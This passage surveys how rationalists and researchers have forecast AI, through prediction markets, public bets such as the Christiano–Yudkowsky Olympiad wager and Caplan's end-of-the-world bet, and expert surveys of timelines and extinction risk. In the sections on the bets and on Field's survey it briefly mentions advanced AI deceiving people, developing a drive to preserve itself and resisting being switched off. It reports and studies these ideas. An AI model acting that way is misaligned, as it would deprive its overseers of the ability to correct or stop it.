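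His example of what a bet reveals is Alfred Wegener, who argued in 1915 that the continents drift. Most of Wegener's contemporaries called this impossible, and geologists began to take it seriously only in the 1960s. If Wegener had offered to stake $1 against $4 on his theory, he would have profited on average only if it had more than a 20% chance of being right. A geologist who thought the chance was close to zero would have expected to profit by accepting the bet, and would have had to explain declining it.

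When two people accept a bet at odds that imply a 20% probability, one thinks the event is at least 20% likely and the other thinks it is at most 20% likely. The bet doesn't show either person's exact estimate. A refusal is harder to interpret, because people also turn down bets when they distrust the judge, dislike gambling or suspect that the other side knows more.

Hanson wanted prediction markets, which he called "idea futures". For example, a bank sells a pair of coupons for $1. One pays $1 if a person lands on Mars by 2020, and the other pays $1 if nobody does. Exactly one will pay, so the bank risks nothing. If people trade the first coupon at 23 cents, the market probability is 23%, and anyone who thinks that figure is wrong can expect to profit by trading, which moves the price. The bank can hold the stakes as shares or bonds, so bettors still earn an ordinary return while they wait.

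He presented the scheme to the Extropians in *Idea Futures*, a 1992 article for their journal. The article opens with questions he thought readers cared about, including when AIs would be "bucking for my job".

### The Foresight Exchange

The article reached a discussion group that met in a bar at the University of Calgary. According to Ars Electronica's *Idea Futures*, two members, Sean Morgan and Mark James, built a web version that used play money and announced it on the Extropians' mailing list in September 1994. The site had about 30 users within a month and more than 600 by the following April. By June 1996 it had over 1,500, according to Hanson's web page on the project, and had taken the name Foresight Exchange.

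Arar (1995), in *On-line users bullish about futures market of punditry*, explains how players priced the claims. They received $50 of play money a week and could pay $50 to post a claim of their own. For each claim, the site showed the highest bid, the lowest offer and the last sale. For the claim that Catholic priests would be free to marry by 2005, these were 18, 23 and 20 cents, so the players gave it a chance of about 20%. They gave 81% to the claim that somebody would launch a real-money version of the game.

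The site's play-money prices were well calibrated. David Pennock and other computer scientists at the NEC Research Institute compared them with what happened, and Discover reported that claims priced at 20 cents had come true about 20% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents about 80% of the time. Foresight Institute's *Idea futures in Science* quotes the team's similar conclusion from a 2001 item in the journal *Science*. But the test could include only claims that had come due, and the site was then less than seven years old, so the result is little evidence of how well calibrated prices are for claims with deadlines decades away.

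Long-range claims about AI traded for real money on a smaller market. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, ran it for its senior associates, using the software behind the Foresight Exchange (Kittlitz, *Status of Idea Futures Project*, 1999). *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (Foresight Institute, 2000) lists three relevant claims. The first number is the most anyone would pay for a $1 coupon, in cents, and the second is the least anyone would accept.

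| Claim | Price in 2000 |
|---|---|
| The first intelligence in a computer will be an upload, a copy of a particular brain | 52–55 |
| Somebody will upload a brain before 2030 | 20–60 |
| World output will double between 2025 and 2030 | 25–50 |

The first price looks bad now, because the AI systems of 2026 are not copies of anyone's brain. The third claim was Hanson's own, and would need growth of almost 15% a year, but the world economy has recently grown by about 3%. A market can't correct a mistake that nearly all its traders share, and these traders were a small circle who had heard the same ideas, including Hanson's about uploads. Members added only $1,300 to the market that year.

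### The logarithmic market scoring rule

In a market this small, somebody who wants to trade may also find nobody to trade with, and the wide gap between 20 and 60 cents probably reflects a shortage of offers. Hanson's early papers proposed an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell, with a sponsor covering its losses. He later developed a version called the logarithmic market scoring rule. Midas Oracle's *Prediction Markets Timeline* traces the rule to the Policy Analysis Market, a Pentagon project for trading forecasts about the Middle East. The Pentagon dropped the project in 2003 after senators condemned it as a market in terrorism, but many company and play-money markets adopted the rule.

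The program keeps count of the shares it has sold on each outcome. Each share pays $1 if its outcome happens. If q_i is the number sold on outcome i, the program calculates

C = b·ln(Σ exp(q_i/b))

and charges each trader the amount by which the trade raises C. The price of a share in outcome i, which is also the market's probability for it, is

p_i = exp(q_i/b) / Σ exp(q_j/b)

The sponsor chooses b, which sets how many shares it takes to move the price.

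For a yes-or-no question with b = 100 and no shares sold, both prices are 50% and C is 100·ln 2, or about 69.3. If a trader buys 50 "yes" shares, C rises to 100·ln(e^0.5 + 1), or about 97.4. The trader pays the difference, about $28.10, and the price of "yes" rises to about 62%. The next 50 shares would cost about $33.90 and raise the price to about 73%.

If the answer is yes, the first trader receives $50, for a profit of about $21.9. If it is no, the trader loses the $28.1. These amounts match the logarithmic score described earlier. With natural logarithms, 100·ln(0.622/0.5) is about 21.9 and 100·ln(0.378/0.5) is about −28.1. So the trader earns the difference between the score for the new probability and the score for the old one, multiplied by b. Because the logarithmic score is proper, traders who care only about expected profit do best by moving the price to their own credence.

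The sponsor pays for the total improvement in the forecast, from the opening price to the correct answer. On a two-way question that opens at 50%, with b = 100, this is at most 100·ln 2, or about $69.3, however many people trade. With b = 1,000 the limit would be about $693, and buying 50 shares would move the price only to 51%. Hanson regarded such subsidies as a way to buy information. A foundation that wanted a forecast could fund a market without deciding which experts to pay.

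In 1996 Hanson still regarded the law as the main obstacle to real-money markets. Betting on anything but sport was illegal almost everywhere, and the American Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) expected any new futures market to set up a physical trading pit. A July 2026 column in Jewish World Review described prediction markets as a "multibillion-dollar industry", led by two companies, Kalshi and Polymarket. Manipulation and fraud had prompted calls in Congress for the CFTC to supervise them more closely. The columnist thought that well-designed polls and play-money markets forecast just as well as real-money markets.

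### The Olympiad wager

The best-known rationalist wager on AI progress involved no money. In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about takeoff and looking for a disagreement they could test soon. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems. In early 2022, Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%". Christiano invited him to raise the figure and, when he didn't, treated it as 16%.

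Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%. This is usually problem 6, but he specified that problem 3 would count instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. He gave a silver or bronze perhaps a 20% chance. Yudkowsky gave no figure for either outcome.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours with no internet or tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind announced a gold days later, and Christiano confirmed that the forecast had come true. Neither system solved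 problem 6, the hardest. A Google system had solved problem 6 in 2024 but not problem 3, which Christiano's terms counted as the hardest that year because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

By Bayes' rule, the gold favours Yudkowsky over Christiano by 16 to 8, or two to one. Someone who had trusted them equally should now give a 67% chance that Yudkowsky is the better guide and 33% that Christiano is. Someone who had trusted Christiano three times as much should still prefer him, by three to two. Christiano called the two-to-one shift one "bit" of credit, meaning one doubling of the odds. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted towards Christiano by only 92 to 84, about an eighth of a bit, and someone who had trusted them equally should then have given a 52% chance that he was the better guide.

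This calculation assumes that the two numbers fairly represent the two men's views of AI, but a commenter on the post objected that they didn't. Neither man had thought about the contest for long, so the commenter would have shifted the odds by a factor of only about 1.05, from 50% to 51%. Christiano largely agreed, and moved the suggestion that a win should double Yudkowsky's weight into a footnote. He had already written that the question had little to do with the deeper dispute, because AI theorem-proving had no trend to extrapolate and attracted little investment, whereas his case for gradual progress concerned fields where many companies compete.

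Another reason not to make much of Yudkowsky's win is that he too thought a gold was unlikely. His Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. One commenter under the post said 30%, on the intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought. The commenter's score of 0.49 beat Yudkowsky's by more than Yudkowsky's beat Christiano's. So did the traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, where an early bet took the price down from 58% to 40%.

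Christiano had said beforehand how an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would change his forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. Each change would roughly double the odds. Few forecasters commit to such updates in advance, and doing so makes it harder to explain away a surprise.

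Other people did bet money on the same result. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* records one such bet and raises the question of how to turn winning into "people actually updating". After Christiano's question resolved, a commenter on his post admitted having lost track of what the two men had disagreed about.

### The bet on the end of the world

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University like Hanson, has won every public bet he has made that has come due. He also thinks the fear of AI is fanciful. In 2016 he asked people who worry about one catastrophe why they don't worry about others too. He published Yudkowsky's reply, in which Yudkowsky asked which steps in the argument about AI he denied (Caplan 2016). The two made a bet in January 2017, and Caplan published its full terms (Caplan 2017).

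Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world counts as not having ended if any biological humans are still walking on the Earth's surface, so Caplan would win even after a disaster that killed almost everyone. He also wins if somebody who controls an AI deliberately uses it to end the world, but not if somebody builds an AI and turns it loose, thinking it a great idea. If everything looks normal, the two will ignore the possibility that an AI is deceiving them or that they live in a simulation. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's main heir if the heir inherits more than $200.

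It is tempting to read a probability off these numbers. If p is the chance that AI ends the world in time, and interest doesn't matter, the bet is fair when

100 = 200(1 − p)

so p = 50%. Caplan should accept if he thinks the chance is lower, and Yudkowsky if he thinks it is higher. But Caplan gave up his $100 for thirteen years. If he could have earned a real return of r a year elsewhere, the bet is fair for him when

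100(1 + r)^13 = 200(1 − p)

He also has to trust Yudkowsky to pay. The table shows the break-even value of p at several rates of return, first if payment is certain and then if there is a 20% chance that it never comes.

| Real return a year | Break-even p, payment certain | Break-even p, 20% risk of non-payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 38% |
| 2% | 35% | 19% |
| 3% | 27% | 8% |
| 4% | 17% | below zero |
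| 5.5% | about 0% | below zero |

At a real interest rate of 5.5%, the $100 would double anyway, so a lender would need to be certain of the world's survival to break even. The same calculation applies to Yudkowsky, with r as the rate at which he could otherwise borrow. If his alternative was a credit card charging more than 5.5% above inflation, he should have taken the money even if he was certain that the world would survive. His side of the bet is therefore compatible with any probability of the world ending, including zero. Caplan saw this and called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either.

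Yudkowsky's own explanation further weakens his bet with Caplan as a test of sincerity. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one that the program AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and one that Donald Trump would not become president. He proposed the bet with Caplan, partly as a joke, to exploit Caplan's habit of winning bets and his own of losing them. He wrote that it did not necessarily reflect "a strong epistemic stance", though he thought it telling that survival until 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably ask for.

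Another commenter, Ted Sanders, suggested that Caplan's skill lay in finding people willing to make bad bets. That is a fair caution about any betting record, because bettors choose their questions and their opponents. If the world is still here in 2030, that will favour someone who gave doom no chance over someone who gave it a 50% chance, but only by two to one, the same ratio as the Olympiad result.

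### Why extinction has no price

Caplan's bet has an unusual structure because an ordinary market can't measure the probability of extinction. Even a person certain of extinction would pay nothing for one of Hanson's coupons that pays $1 if humanity is extinct by 2100, because nobody would be left to collect. The opposite coupon, which pays $1 if humanity survives, is worth as much as a safe bond to everybody, because the bond would also be useless after extinction. The price of either coupon would therefore imply that the probability of extinction is zero, whatever the traders believed.

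Prices for such claims can also imply a risk above zero for reasons unrelated to danger. In 2003 players on the Foresight Exchange could trade the claims that 1 January 2007 and 1 January 2015 "will exist". O'Connor (2003), in *Foresight Exchange*, found them trading at 95% and 93%. The first price implied a 5% chance that 2007 would never arrive, which nobody believed. O'Connor explains that players had limited play money, and buying a near-certain claim tied up money they could have used for more profitable trades until the claim paid out. An error of five percentage points could be much larger than the small probabilities that matter most in forecasting extinction.

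In Caplan's end-of-the-world bets, the optimist pays the pessimist in advance. He reports making a second such bet, with Greg Colburn, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. The pessimist must be free to spend the money before the end, so it can't stay in an investment fund as the stakes in an idea futures market can. The terms of the bet therefore reflect the interest rate as well as the probability that the world will end.

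One of Yudkowsky's older bets avoids part of the problem, because the winner would be alive to collect. A commenter under Caplan's post had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky must pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals and the world survives it. Ignoring interest, he gains on average only if the chance of both happening is less than 1%. The bet is therefore some evidence of how dangerous he thinks such an AI would be, but not of whether anyone will build one.

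Other people look for a proxy, something that would happen before extinction or alongside a rising risk of it. Some AI pessimists say they have acted on their beliefs by buying shares in Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI companies need. Some economists look at long-term interest rates, because people who expect to die soon have less reason to save, so lenders would demand a higher return. But Nvidia's shares can do just as well if AI turns out to be safe and useful, and people who expect AI to make them rich also have less reason to save, so a rise in either measure could reflect hopes for a very good future or fears of a very bad one.

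Bets on economic growth have the same weakness, and bettors sometimes accept it openly. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a wager with Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who expects AI to transform the economy but is undecided about whether the result will be good or bad. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan judges that any one of several dramatic changes, including a fourfold rise in world output, has plausibly happened by the end of 2044.

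Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed most about economic growth, and they tried to bet on it. Yudkowsky thought it less likely than Christiano did that the world economy would ever double within four years before the world ended. Christiano offered to concede if output grew by 50% in a year after growing by less than 10% the year before, since a four-year doubling would then probably never happen. He admitted that these conditions were rather arbitrary and that Yudkowsky might not get paid until right before the end. They had also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he too could risk being badly wrong, but found no clean disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days".

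## Surveys of experts and of the community itself

A bet shows the views of only two people, who may not be typical. In the early 2010s, researchers with ties to the rationalists began collecting opinions in bulk to find out what a whole field expected of AI. They first drew on old books and articles, then wrote to experts. Their surveys have supplied some of the most widely quoted numbers in the debate about AI risk.

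### Ninety-five old predictions

Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer on AI risk, examined past forecasts in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). The Singularity Institute had gathered 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950. Armstrong and Sotala found 95 among them that gave a timeline for human-level AI, and reduced each to a single date.

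More than a third of the 95 predictions put AI's arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, the most popular range. People whose dates had already passed had favoured a similar interval. This suggests that predictors learned little over the decades, since the expected wait should otherwise have shrunk. Twenty years is also convenient for predictors, because it is near enough to interest an audience and far enough away that few will remember to check. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular suspicion, that futurists expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

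Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like amateurs' predictions, which suggested that AI researchers knew nothing useful about the question. This finding was a spreadsheet error, which Katja Grace discovered in 2015 at AI Impacts, a research group that she and Christiano had founded and that MIRI hosted in its early years. The public data had no column for whether a person was an expert, but it had one for predictions that rested on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained intuition or an amateur's appeal to experts. That column marked 62 predictions and left 33 unmarked, exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts in the paper. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had probably misread the column.

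When AI Impacts sorted the predictors by occupation, it found that futurists and people working specifically on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. They may have known more, or people who think general AI is close may be more likely to choose to work on it. AI Impacts also pointed out that people who expect AI soon have more reason to announce it than people who expect nothing for a century, but it estimated that this moved the median public prediction by less than a decade.

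The clustering remained after these corrections. It is a good reason to distrust any one person's date, but it is little evidence of when AI will arrive, since people who keep predicting that AI is twenty years away will eventually be right.

### Müller and Bostrom

A survey that asks everyone in a defined group can reduce the bias towards people who have something to announce. In January 2015, AI Impacts knew of twelve surveys on the timing of human-level AI. The best known was by Bostrom and another philosopher, Vincent Müller, who questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied (31%).

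Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such a machine would exist, assuming no major disruption to science. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". They gave the worst outcome an average probability of 18%.

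The 18% average estimate for existential catastrophe depends heavily on who was asked. The largest group, 72 people who had attended two conferences on general AI in Oxford, one of them about its impacts, gave an average of 24%. The 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers gave an average of 8%, and their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050, ten years later than the overall median. The published catastrophe estimates are averages, so they can't be compared directly with the medians in later surveys.

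### The AI Impacts surveys

Grace has led a larger series of surveys, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her team writes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, rather than choosing experts by reputation or attendance. In 2016 and 2022 it covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In October 2023 it covered six venues and 20,066 email addresses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team first offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group responded much more often, so the team offered everyone the money.

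| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of human-level AI | 50% chance of automating every occupation | Chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | not asked | mean 18% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | median 5%, mean 14% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | median 5%, mean 9% |

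The first two rows come from surveys that asked different questions, so the jump from 2040 to 2061 doesn't mean that experts became more cautious. Müller and Bostrom asked when machines could work in most professions as well as a typical human. AI Impacts set a much higher bar, asking when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

The drop from 2060 to 2047 is more informative, because the wording stayed the same. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the fourteen months between the two surveys. Grace and colleagues checked whether adding new conferences had caused the change and found that researchers from the original two held views very similar to those of the full sample. People in the field seem to have been surprised.

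A date such as 2047 is calculated from all the respondents' answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The team fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points and then averaged the curves, and the average reaches 50% in 2047. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging depend on judgement calls. One is how to treat people who answer "never". The team entered 100 million years for them and found that the exact figure made no difference.

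The team also asked about the intelligence explosion that Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated on Overcoming Bias fifteen years earlier. The question described the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. Of the 299 researchers whose answers are reported in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly right, 47% thought it unlikely, and 24% put the chances at about even. The median answer had not changed since 2016.

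### Tasks and occupations

The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, and the same chance that they would be able to do every occupation by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. But each of the first three AI Impacts surveys found a gap of more than sixty years between the two forecasts.

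Nobody has fully explained why the answers to the two questions differ. Different people answered them, 1,714 on tasks and 774 on occupations, but Grace's team assigned them at random. The people asked about occupations had first estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Perhaps full automation seems harder when people think about a specific job, such as surgeon, than when they think about "tasks" in general. Some people may also have imagined employers adopting the machines, although both questions specified that only feasibility mattered. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue undisturbed.

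The form of the question about tasks also affected the answers. Half the respondents gave the years in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the others gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. Respondents put a 50% chance 17 years away when asked for years and 34 years away when asked for probabilities. Grace and colleagues gave the two forms equal weight.

These effects are as large as the changes that make the news. Most respondents probably have no settled forecast of human-level AI and work one out when asked. Changes between surveys can still be informative if the wording stays fixed, but no single date deserves much trust. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* led with the early date, but a journalist who wanted a calmer headline could have used 2116.

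Some rationalists doubt that either date is much use. A commenter under AI Impacts' announcement on LessWrong objected that AI could kill everyone before anybody saw it automate every task or job.

### Why the typical answer is 5% and the average is 16%

In 2023 AI Impacts asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question.

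| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median is the middle answer, and it stays the same however extreme the answers above it are. The mean is the sum of all the answers divided by the number of people, so a pessimistic minority can raise it a lot. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%, the same values as in the first row.

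The real answers were about that spread out, with an interquartile range (the gap between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the list) of 19 percentage points. The median was 5%, so the lower of those two answers was between 0% and 5%, and the upper one was between 19% and 24%. About a quarter of the researchers therefore gave a probability of roughly 20% or more, while at least half gave 5% or less.

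The median, 5%, better describes a typical researcher, but readers who see only that figure miss how many researchers are very worried. The mean, 16%, is closer to what somebody should believe if they picked one researcher at random and trusted that person's answer. Without the median, though, readers will think the typical researcher is very worried.

The table also contains a contradiction. Extinction through humans losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is one of the ways AI might cause extinction. But its median was twice as high, as it had been in 2022. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the groups were assigned at random and should have given similar answers. The detail about losing control may have made extinction seem more probable by making it easier to picture, an effect Kahneman and Tversky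 had found long before.

Research for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought forecasters and experts together, found a larger effect. College graduates who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, gave probabilities of extinction from AI almost a million times lower than others did. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a researcher who meant one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would end up at 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who had not. These points answer the worry about rounding, but nobody has tested the effect of showing AI researchers the examples of rare events.

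### The Millennium problem

AI Impacts ran its latest survey, of more than a thousand researchers, in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares one of its forecasts with what happened. The researchers' median estimate was that AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium problems. In the month the survey came out, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

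The 2023 respondents had predicted the same milestone for 2050, 27 years away. So the forecast had moved about four years further off when the event was less than two years away.

If the chance of a solution had been the same every year, a median of 2054 would imply about a 4% chance of one by September 2026. Other forecasters did better on similar questions at around the same time. The 17 people who had answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median of December 2035 and gave about a 26% chance of a solution before 2030, even though the question's terms were stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median forecast among 339 experts was a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

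Publishing at an AI conference is evidence that someone understands how AI works, but Grace and colleagues are careful not to claim that it makes anyone a good forecaster. The surveyed researchers badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. This gives some reason to suspect that their dates for human-level AI are also too late, though human-level AI would also have to do physical tasks such as wiring a house, where progress may have been slower. The error has no obvious bearing on their 5% estimate for extinction, which is a judgement about what happens after such an AI exists.

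### Surveyors with a stake in the answer

Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence* when he surveyed the experts, and Grace's group began at MIRI. Both already thought AI dangerous, so they may have biased their surveys toward that view, either by attracting worried respondents or by choosing questions that produce worrying answers.

Grace has a strong reply to the objection that people's views on AI risk affected who responded. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. In 2022 she had sent invitations with different logos, including those of MIRI and Oxford, and between 8% and 9% of people responded whichever logo they saw. This was not a careful experiment, but a large effect of the logo on response rates would have been visible. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey, so few people can have quit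 because they objected to a question about extinction.

Her best evidence is that researchers who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Only about 10% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest, so committed safety researchers can't have produced the result alone. It didn't come from inexperienced students either. Among researchers with more than 10,000 citations, 56% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, as did 48% of those with twenty years or more in their field and 58% of all respondents.

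For comparison, Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put an adapted version of the extinction question to people attending a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median answer was already between 40% and 60%. The questions were not identical, because Kestin and Soares told their audience to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded. Still, the result shows roughly how an audience attracted by the danger answers, and the AI Impacts respondents answered very differently.

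In 2023, 85% of the researchers invited did not respond, and the exact median is less reliable than Grace suggests. Among those who answered, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If less than about 49% of nonrespondents would have done the same, the median for the whole group would fall below 5%. A difference that small between the two groups could easily go unnoticed. The broader finding, that many researchers see at least a 5% chance, is much more reliable. Even if only a quarter of nonrespondents would have said 5% or more, about 30% of the whole group would have.

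The choice of questions is harder to defend, because every survey has to leave something out. AI Impacts did ask about eleven other dangers. The spread of false information worried the most people, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. 55% of researchers said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Someone with different interests could have made a headline out of either figure. The community's influence is clearest in the decision to ask thousands of researchers for a probability of human extinction, and to ask again in every later survey.

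Grace also concedes that the question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and that some respondents wrote comments about disasters other than extinction. So nobody knows how much of the 5% is the probability that everyone dies.

### Why experts disagree

These surveys measure how much researchers disagree but don't explain why. Field (2025) looked for the reasons in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. He used the language model Claude to extract objections to worrying about AI from transcripts of 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers, then turned the nine most common into claims that respondents could rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He defined AGI as a system better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

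| Statement (average rating) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. Some respondents see AI as a tool that its users can control. They tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that somebody can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. Others see advanced AI as an agent, more like a new species, which will develop a drive to preserve itself. Respondents agreed more about what to do. About 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who thought those risks were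 overstated.

The least worried people also knew the least about AI safety. In Field's survey, 63% of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AIs with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that AI safety needs better explanations of such concepts.

That would help if ignorance causes the lack of concern, but the data fit the opposite explanation equally well, that people who aren't worried have no reason to read about AI safety. His test also favours readers of one literature. Yudkowsky coined "coherent extrapolated volition", the most obscure of the four safety terms, and researchers can think hard about dangerous AI without having come across it. The safety researchers knew somewhat less than their colleagues about ordinary machine learning. There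 were only about ten of them, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study, so their results may not represent safety researchers elsewhere.

The row on existing methods may be the most important. Someone who thinks today's techniques can't lead to AGI has a good reason to worry less, even if they accept every argument about what AGI would do. Evidence could settle that disagreement, because people can observe what the techniques achieve.

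### What LessWrong readers expected

The rationalists also surveyed themselves. Alexander ran most of the early LessWrong surveys, and 1,090 people took the one in 2011. He asked them to assume that a "singularity" would happen and to give the year by which it was 50% likely to have happened. The median answer was 2080 in 2011, 2014 and 2016. The mean was useless in several years because a few people entered enormous numbers.

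The site's readers did not expect a singularity soon, even though its founder feared an imminent intelligence explosion. Their date was later than 2061, the year conference authors gave in 2016 for human-level AI, although a singularity would presumably come some time after human-level AI.

Alexander also asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. From 2011 to 2014, the most common answer every year was an engineered pandemic, and only about 15% of respondents chose AI. Critics who treat "the rationalists" as having a single view on AI overlook the many members who came for the essays on reasoning, or for Harry Potter fan fiction, and didn't share the founder's main worry.

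Alexander also tested whether people who often discussed calibration were well calibrated themselves. In 2011 he asked when Newton published the *Principia* and how likely each person's guess was to be within 15 years of the truth. In 2012 he asked for the year of Thomas Bayes's birth. Those who felt surest were right less often than they expected, which is a common mistake. A single question is a poor test because everyone gets the same one, so a trickier question makes the whole group look overconfident. The 2014 survey had ten questions, but even ten general-knowledge questions, with answers that anyone can look up, reveal little about whether the same people's probabilities for the year 2100 are any good.

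### How "a 10% chance of extinction" reached the newspapers

In March 2023 the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin told audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because they could not control AI. With the historian Yuval Noah Harari, they repeated the figure in *The New York Times*, citing AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which they said had questioned more than 700 researchers.

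Critics soon noticed that far fewer than 700 people had answered the question behind the claim. The famous 10% figure was the median answer of the 162 people who answered a version about human inability to control AI. Another 149 people answered a version about AI advances in general, and their median was lower, at 5%.

The complaint about the small sample is weaker than it looks, because Grace's team also asked nearly everyone how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI would be. Of the 559 people who answered, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" effects, with human extinction as the example, so "about half" was a reasonable summary. The changes in wording were a more serious problem. The newspaper article kept the phrase about disempowerment, in brackets, but shorter versions mentioned only extinction. Few people who repeated the claim added that the other half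 had given less than 10%, or that five in six of the researchers invited had not replied.

AI Impacts' own publicity was sometimes imprecise too. In a post that DailyAI reproduced, it wrote of the 2023 results that "a third to a half give over 10%". The figures, between 38% and 51%, are for people who gave 10% or more, including many who said exactly 10% because respondents often choose round numbers. In *TIME*, Pillay (2024) wrote that researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research", but 70% wanted society to give it more priority, 22% were content with the current level and 8% wanted less.

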